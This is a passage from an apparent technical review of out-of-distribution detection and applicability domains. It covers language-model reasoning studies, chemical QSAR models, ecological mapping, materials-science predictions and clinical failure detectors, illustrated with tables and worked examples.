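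The absence of a match is even harder to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, but every new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first much less often than a rival method did.

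### Resemblance to the training text

Perplexity can also serve as a rough measure of how familiar a text is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it this way and finds that, for OLMo, the perplexity of a statement correlates closely with how often its word sequences occur in the training data. But a simple text, such as a page that repeats one letter, can have low perplexity even when it is unfamiliar, just as a simple image can have high likelihood even when it is unfamiliar.

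Another approach measures the perplexity of the model's own output, on the theory that perplexity rises when the input is unfamiliar. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared this with scores based on embeddings. One model was trained to summarise BBC news, and its out-of-distribution inputs were other news articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. Another was trained to translate English into French, and its out-of-distribution inputs included medical, legal and religious texts. The table gives AUROCs for scores computed from the output.

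| Score | Summaries, average | Summaries, CNN and Daily Mail only | Translations, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AP-OOD | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Perplexity was worse than chance at telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an article has many more good summaries than a sentence has good translations. Suppose a familiar article allows eight equally good words at every point in the summary. The perplexity is then 8, even though the summary is good. If the model instead gives an unfamiliar article a stock sentence, with a probability of 0.9 for each word, the perplexity is 1.1. Earlier researchers found that a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles with just such a sentence, "All images are copyrighted".

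Embedding scores usually average the embeddings of all the tokens first, which can erase the difference between genuine and foreign texts. Suppose that every genuine text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every foreign text has two tokens, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All the averages are (0, 0), so distances between them can't separate the two kinds of text. AP-OOD learns directions w from genuine texts and weights each token z in proportion to exp(β w·z), where β controls how uneven the weights are. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the genuine tokens have w·z values of 2 and −2, whose weighted average is 1.93. For the foreign tokens, both values of w·z are 0, and so is their weighted average, so the detector can tell the texts apart.

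AP-OOD improved the results on summarization considerably, but on translation it still accepted 70% of inputs from outside the training distribution when set to accept 95% of those from within it. The summarization and translation models each have a single narrow task, so their training distributions are fairly clear. Hofmann and colleagues list further obstacles for a general language model. Its training data may be secret, the data is so broad that text unlike anything in it is hard to find, and training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution counts as the training distribution.

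Researchers can avoid these obstacles by testing inputs against a smaller distribution that they choose. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a simple detector based on the angle between embeddings worked very well with LLaMA models, and fine-tuning on the in-distribution data could improve detection further. A bank could use such a detector to identify chatbot questions unrelated to banking, but not to determine whether a question resembles LLaMA's original training text.

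Other studies adapt OOD detectors to catch false answers rather than inputs from outside the training distribution. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of the next token as classification, with the vocabulary as the classes, and reports strong results on reasoning tasks.

### Reasoning tests with known training data

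Researchers can find out whether a task needs something that the training data doesn't teach by generating all the data themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The tasks apply two operations to strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

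In one study, researchers trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. The models always got both the steps and the answer right on combinations of operations that had occurred in training. In one test, training had included every pair of operations except one letter move followed by another. On that pair, the models always got the first step right but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. They evidently continued with a combination from training.

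In another test, models learned to change the letters first and then move one, and were then asked to do this in the reverse order. Their final answers were all correct, but their written steps were always wrong. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a model can follow the order it learned and still get the right answer, a mistake that checking only final answers would miss.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. However, they quickly learned a previously unseen combination when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

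Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support such a conclusion. He adds that the tasks are computation and don't require comparing approaches or abandoning a bad one, and that people also reason badly outside their own fields. The objection about the tasks still stands, but the one about size is now much weaker, because models of up to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, as did pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters after fine-tuning.

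The theorem in the paper gives less support than it seems to. It states that the expected error on test data is at most the training error, plus a small term for the finite sample, plus

2B · Δ,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test combinations never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error. The theorem therefore allows the models to fail on new combinations, but it equally allows them to succeed.

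A later experiment was much more successful. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on short chains of five operations such as reversing a string or doubling its symbols, then tested it on longer chains.

| Chains in training | Accuracy, 3 steps | Accuracy, 9 steps | Accuracy, 9 steps, without written reasoning |
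|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 92% | 22% | 1% |
| 3 steps | 99% | 79% | 5% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 90% | 6% |

No chain of nine steps occurred in training, so Δ is again 1. Liang and colleagues explain the success with a theorem of their own. The error on a whole chain is at most the sum of the errors on its individual steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The model's error on a new chain can therefore be small if each step resembles a step in the training data.

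Individual steps seem to be harder in long chains, however. If each step succeeded independently and at the same rate, 99.3% accuracy on three steps would imply 98% on nine, but the actual figure was 79%. One possible reason is that the prompt for a long chain contains a longer list of operations than any in training. Each written step also has to record everything the next one needs. When Liang and colleagues left out the list of remaining operations, accuracy on seven steps fell from 85% to 68%.

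Variety in the training data probably explains part of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, which a model can learn one by one, while five operations make up to 125 sequences of three. Other studies support this explanation only partly. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can learn to handle new combinations if they are large enough and have enough varied training data, but that wide coverage isn't enough for some task structures.

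Distance from the training data can also be a matter of degree. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. With many attempts, the models could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. After further training on the problems with 11 to 14 operations, using reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, the models also improved on those with 15 to 20, which were farther from the original training data.

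They also tested whether a skill transfers to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. If the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, reinforcement learning didn't help. If it made up 1%, all of it very simple problems, the models could solve problems with 20 operations in that setting after reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), pretrained models got better at real questions after training on invented worlds that shared no facts with reality. In these cases, whether the training data included the parts of a problem evidently mattered more than whether it covered the same subject.

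### Proofs that were not in the training data

The models in these experiments are all much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which have solved problems that no person had solved. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and released it on November 20. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified it.

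The proof reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* could not have been in Claude's training text, so language models can do more than repeat what they have read. It is harder to tell whether the steps were unlike anything in that text. According to the article, the argument builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in the old proof doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge, the mathematician, found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

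According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Square roots often appear as cut-off points in number theory, so Claude could have been applying a familiar technique in a new setting. But this single step is little evidence about the rest of the work, and Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In August, Anthropic had described an earlier result by Claude on a related problem as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

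Searching Claude's training text for each step would help, but the text isn't public. A search would also need a rule for what counts as the same step. Every line of a Lean proof follows from fixed rules, so no single line is new in that sense, even when the whole argument is. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao expected in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection could consist entirely of familiar parts, like the nine-step chains. If every combination of familiar parts counts as inside the training distribution, then much undiscovered mathematics does too, and being inside the distribution no longer means that a task is easy or the answer reliable.

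Mathematicians could trust the proof without settling any of this, because Lean checks the steps regardless of how the model found them. Most uses of language models have no such checker. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. For example, a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding.

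## Use in chemistry, ecology, materials science and medicine

The only way to check a predicted toxicity is to test the molecule, which is the work the prediction was supposed to avoid. Chemists therefore try to work out beforehand which molecules a model is reliable for, and they call this range its applicability domain. *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* cites a common definition, the range of structures and responses "in which the model makes predictions with a given reliability". Under this definition, a molecule's distance from the training data helps identify the domain only if it predicts the model's error.

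The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, accepts a model's predictions where experiments are missing, provided that the model is valid. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* explains that validity depends on five principles the OECD adopted in 2004, one of which calls for a defined applicability domain. Many researchers ignore this principle, and *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 of them, or about 37%.

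### Leverage

Older chemical models describe a molecule by a few numbers called descriptors, such as its weight. The leverage of a molecule with descriptors x is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where each row of X holds the descriptors of one training molecule. Leverage grows with the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. With p descriptors and n training molecules, the usual warning limit, which *Integrated In Silico Discovery of Thymoquinone Analogs Targeting the Keap1–Nrf2 Pathway* also uses, is

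h* = 3(p + 1)/n.

If X includes a column of ones for the model's constant term, the limit is three times the average leverage of the training molecules. Suppose there are 100 training molecules and one descriptor, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A molecule with descriptor value x then has leverage h = (1 + x²)/100, and the limit is 0.06, so the rule rejects molecules more than 2.24 standard deviations from the mean. If the descriptor is normally distributed, the rule rejects about 2.5% of molecules from the training distribution.

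The limit becomes far too lax as descriptors are added. With p independent descriptors, the rule rejects a molecule only if its squared distance from the centre exceeds 3p + 2. For molecules from the training distribution, the squared distance has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(2p). With 100 descriptors, the limit is therefore 302, which is 14 standard deviations above the mean. Molecules from a different source would usually pass even if every descriptor varied 1.6 times as much as in the training data.

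### Error and similarity between molecules

Many chemists compare molecules by their fingerprints, which are long lists of zeros and ones that record which small fragments a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. Fragments that both molecules lack don't count, so adding such fragments to the list doesn't change the similarity.

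Researchers test whether similarity predicts error by sorting test molecules into quarters according to their similarity to the training data. The table shows three cases. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* models how strongly molecules block an enzyme involved in blood clotting. *ToxLens* (2026) predicts the results of toxicity tests, including one for binding to the oestrogen receptor. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* covers PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always predicting the average. The AUROC here measures how well the model ranks active molecules above inactive ones.

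| Prediction | Measure | Least similar quarter | Second | Third | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | R² | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Oestrogen receptor | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| PFAS | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The thrombin model also had a formal domain, whose limit was the average distance between neighbouring molecules in the development data plus three standard deviations. R² was 0.60 for the 962 test molecules inside the domain and about zero for the 76 outside, so the rule did exclude a group that the model could not predict. But the least similar quarter of the test molecules, which the model predicted badly, contains about 260 molecules, so most of them lay inside the domain.

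In *ToxLens*, the AUROC averaged over all tests rose from 0.77 for the quarter of compounds least similar to the training data to 0.86 for the most similar quarter. The oestrogen receptor test showed one of the clearer rises, while the AUROC for the Ames test of mutations changed little.

For PFAS, similarity made almost no difference. The researchers had held out whole clusters of related molecules, so even the most similar quarter of the test compounds was not very close to the training data. They warn against using this result to justify extrapolation, because most of the 20,793 PFAS compounds outside the test are farther from the training data than any test compound.

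Similarity to the training data was also a poor guide to error in *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure*. Discarding the 75% of molecules least similar to the training data lowered the typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60. Similarity can fail partly because a small change to a molecule sometimes has a large effect. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) describes such "cliffs", where near neighbours in the training data mislead the model.

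An average error rate can hide which kind of error increases far from the training data. *Support Vector Machine model for hERG inhibitory activities* presents a model that predicts whether a drug blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can disturb the heartbeat. For molecules whose similarity to the training data was below 0.6, the model missed more than half of the blockers but recognised non-blockers as well as it did among more similar molecules. For molecules this far from the training data, a prediction of "non-blocker" therefore deserves much less trust than a prediction of "blocker".

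The choice of coordinates also matters. In *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026), a new fingerprint identified low-error molecules better than the others compared in five of seven tasks. For *Odor-Sight*, a neural network that predicts whether molecules have an odour, a novelty score computed from an intermediate layer ranked wrong predictions above right ones with an AUROC of 0.74. The same score computed from the final layer did no better than chance (0.51), as one would expect if that layer had discarded the relevant information. The network's error rate was 9.2% inside its domain and 15.0% outside, but the second figure is based on six errors among 40 molecules. If the true rate were 9.2% everywhere, a sample of 40 would still contain six or more errors about 16% of the time.

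Distance has an advantage over disagreement among several models when a compound lies outside the domain. In *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds*, similarity was much better at identifying bad predictions there, while disagreement was slightly better inside the domain. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) similarly proposes using the domain to tell when a model's uncertainty estimates, including conformal ones, are less reliable.

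### The area of applicability in ecology

Ecologists train models at places where someone has counted species or sampled the soil, then use climate maps to predict the rest of a continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error should hold. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. Their method works as follows:

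1. Scale each predictor, such as rainfall, to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance to the model, for example the increase in error when its values are shuffled.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training point in these coordinates.
4. Divide by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
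5. Compute the index of every training point in the same way, but measure to the nearest point in a different fold. The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile.

In one example, a new point lies 114.05 from the nearest training point, and the average distance is 124.1. Dividing the first distance by the second gives an index of 0.92, which puts the point outside the area. If the middle half of the training values ran from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold could be at most 0.3 + 1.5 · 0.2 = 0.6.

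Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on invented quantities that depended on six climate variables, so they knew the true values everywhere on their map of Europe. They sampled 25 to 100 places and trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 19 climate variables. Over 972 simulations, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error on average, and the error outside was considerably larger. In one case with 50 sampled places and values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside, compared with 0.08 in cross-validation.

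The weighting in step 2 reduces the effect of irrelevant coordinates. In the case with 50 places, the correlation between the index and the true error was 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without. In a preprint of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) wrote that weighting "effectively alleviates the curse of dimensionality" but acknowledged that it lacks a formal statistical argument.

The remedy has a drawback, because a predictor can be unimportant to the model only because it hardly varied in training. If every sampled place lies between 0 and 50 metres above sea level, altitude may get a weight near zero, and the altitude of a mountain top will then have almost no effect on the index. Other predictors, such as temperature, may still show that the mountain top differs from the sampled places. The index also depends on how the data are recorded. Replacing rainfall by its logarithm leaves a random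 forest's predictions unchanged but can change the area of applicability considerably.

Inside the area, the index predicts the error at a particular place poorly. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate local error, the estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error. A single isolated training point can make a place look well covered, so Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, count the training points within the threshold distance. In a simulation with randomly placed samples, estimates from this count explained 74% of the variation in local error, compared with 57% for the index. With clustered samples, the figures were 71% and 40%. (These percentages come from two simulations, so they aren't comparable with the 21%, which is an average over 972.) Both studies used simulated quantities that the predictors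 determine almost completely. Where important predictors are missing, much of the error is unrelated to coverage, and neither measure can be expected to do as well.

### New materials that were not new to the model

Materials scientists have also tried measuring how densely the training data surround a material. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps. To calculate a material's dissimilarity, the method divides its density by the highest density at any training example and subtracts the result from 1. Unlike a convex hull, the resulting domain can consist of several separate regions.

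One materials science study tested whether dissimilarity to the training data could identify predictions outside a model's domain. It used five data sets and four types of model, and held out whole clusters of materials as well as random ones. A prediction counted as outside the domain if its error was larger than the typical distance between a value and the average. When the predictions were sorted into ten groups by dissimilarity, a threshold perfectly separated the good groups from the bad ones in 16 of the 20 combinations of data set and model.

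Single predictions were harder to separate. For random forests that predict how easily impurities move through metals, 96% of accepted predictions were good, compared with 57% of all predictions. For superconductors, both figures were 62%, because the chosen threshold accepted practically everything. The same happened in seven of the 20 combinations. Schultz and colleagues summarise detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are good with the share of good ones accepted. The superconductor model's F1 was 0.77, the same score that a rule accepting every input gets. Dissimilarity carried some information in all 20 cases, so a stricter threshold could do better, but it would also reject more good predictions.

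The number of features had a moderate effect. On the impurity data, F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000. Features beyond the first 25 hardly improved the predictions, so they were again largely irrelevant coordinates.

People sometimes misjudge which inputs lie outside a model's training distribution. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built over 700 tests, for example by removing every material that contains a certain element from the training data and then predicting the energies of those materials. The neural network ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements removed from one database. To see why, Li and colleagues compressed the model's internal representations to two dimensions and estimated the density of the training data around each test material.

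For models trained on simpler materials, 92% of materials with five or more elements lay within the region covered by the training data, so they were a less demanding test than they had seemed. When the training data contained no oxygen, 87% of oxygen compounds lay outside that region. R² was close to zero for these compounds and above 0.9 for the rest. More training data did not always improve predictions for materials outside the region. When the training set without hydrogen grew from 10,000 to a million materials, the error on hydrogen compounds increased fivefold.

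A match in the model's representation is weaker evidence than a match in the materials themselves, because a network can represent unfamiliar inputs much like familiar ones, and compressing that representation to two dimensions loses more information. The small errors support the view that most of the tests were easy, but density was only loosely related to error for individual materials.

### Rare inputs and false alarms in medicine

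Hospitals use models on many patients, few of whom may be foreign to the model. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs while raising a false alarm on 5% of genuine ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 99,900 are genuine. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. With conformal p-values, a detector needs about a thousand calibration examples before it can reject anything at that rate. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it ignores how common OOD inputs are. Whether it is acceptable for only 1.9% of alarms to be right depends on what has to be done after each one. Checking 5,090 scans to find 95 bad ones may be worthwhile if a technician only has to glance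 at each scan, but it probably isn't if a doctor must repeat each examination.

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, studied a model already in use that outlines the liver in CT scans. Three readers rated its outlines for 400 patients from the hospital's own database and 100 from an external database drawn from 69 sites in seven countries. By majority vote, 13 of the internal outlines and five of the external ones needed major corrections. The study tested how well detectors found these failures, whether or not the scans were out of distribution. The best detector compares the outlines from five versions of the network, each trained on a different part of the data, and measures how much of their surfaces agree to within 2 millimetres.

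| Detector | Failures missed, internal | False alarms, internal | Failures missed, external | False alarms, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 46% | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Energy | 69% | 15% | 100% | 40% |
| Variation between five networks | 23% | 37% | 0% | 46% |
| Agreement of surfaces | 0% | 12% | 0% | 23% |

On the internal scans, even the best detector raised about 46 false alarms and 13 correct ones, so only 22% of its alarms were correct. That is far better than in the example, mainly because failures were over 30 times as common. On the external scans, its false alarm rate nearly doubled, although its AUROC rose from 0.97 to 1.00. The detector still ranked the scans well, but the threshold, which Bennett and colleagues had set on 400 other scans from their own database, was no longer suitable.

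The detector caught all 18 failures, but its true miss rate is uncertain, since a detector that misses 15% of failures would still catch all 18 about 5% of the time. What counts as a failure also depends on the reader. In the most experienced radiologist's judgment alone, about 10% of the internal outlines were failures, three times the majority's figure, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been on outlines that this radiologist would have corrected.

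Detectors can look much better on test sets that researchers assemble themselves. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* combined microscope slides from the training source with a constructed set of OOD slides. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.960 and caught 91.9% of the OOD slides at a threshold where 90% of alarms were right. The 90% figure depends on the share of slides that were OOD. If half were, the detector raised false alarms on about 10% of in-distribution slides. With the same detection and false alarm rates but only 1 OOD slide in 1,000, fewer than 1% of alarms would be right.

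Too many alarms can lead staff to ignore them. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and was in use at hundreds of American hospitals. An outside evaluation at one large hospital found that it raised alerts for 18% of all stays yet missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The model does not look for OOD inputs, but alarms from an OOD detector put the same burden on staff.

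Field studies can measure how often failures occur, what share of alarms is correct and whether a threshold still works at another hospital. Benchmarks can't measure these things, because their designers choose how many foreign inputs to include and usually set the threshold on the same kind of genuine data they test on. But a field study with only 18 failures has too few to show which kinds a detector misses, or why. In controlled tests, such as those that recoloured marks on skin photographs, researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the change on as many images as they need.

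Field evidence is also slow to collect. Experts would need to check about 3,000 scans to find 100 failures at the internal failure rate of 3%, and 100,000 scans at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Bennett and colleagues add that they may have to repeat the work whenever the model is updated, because the old threshold may no longer suit it.
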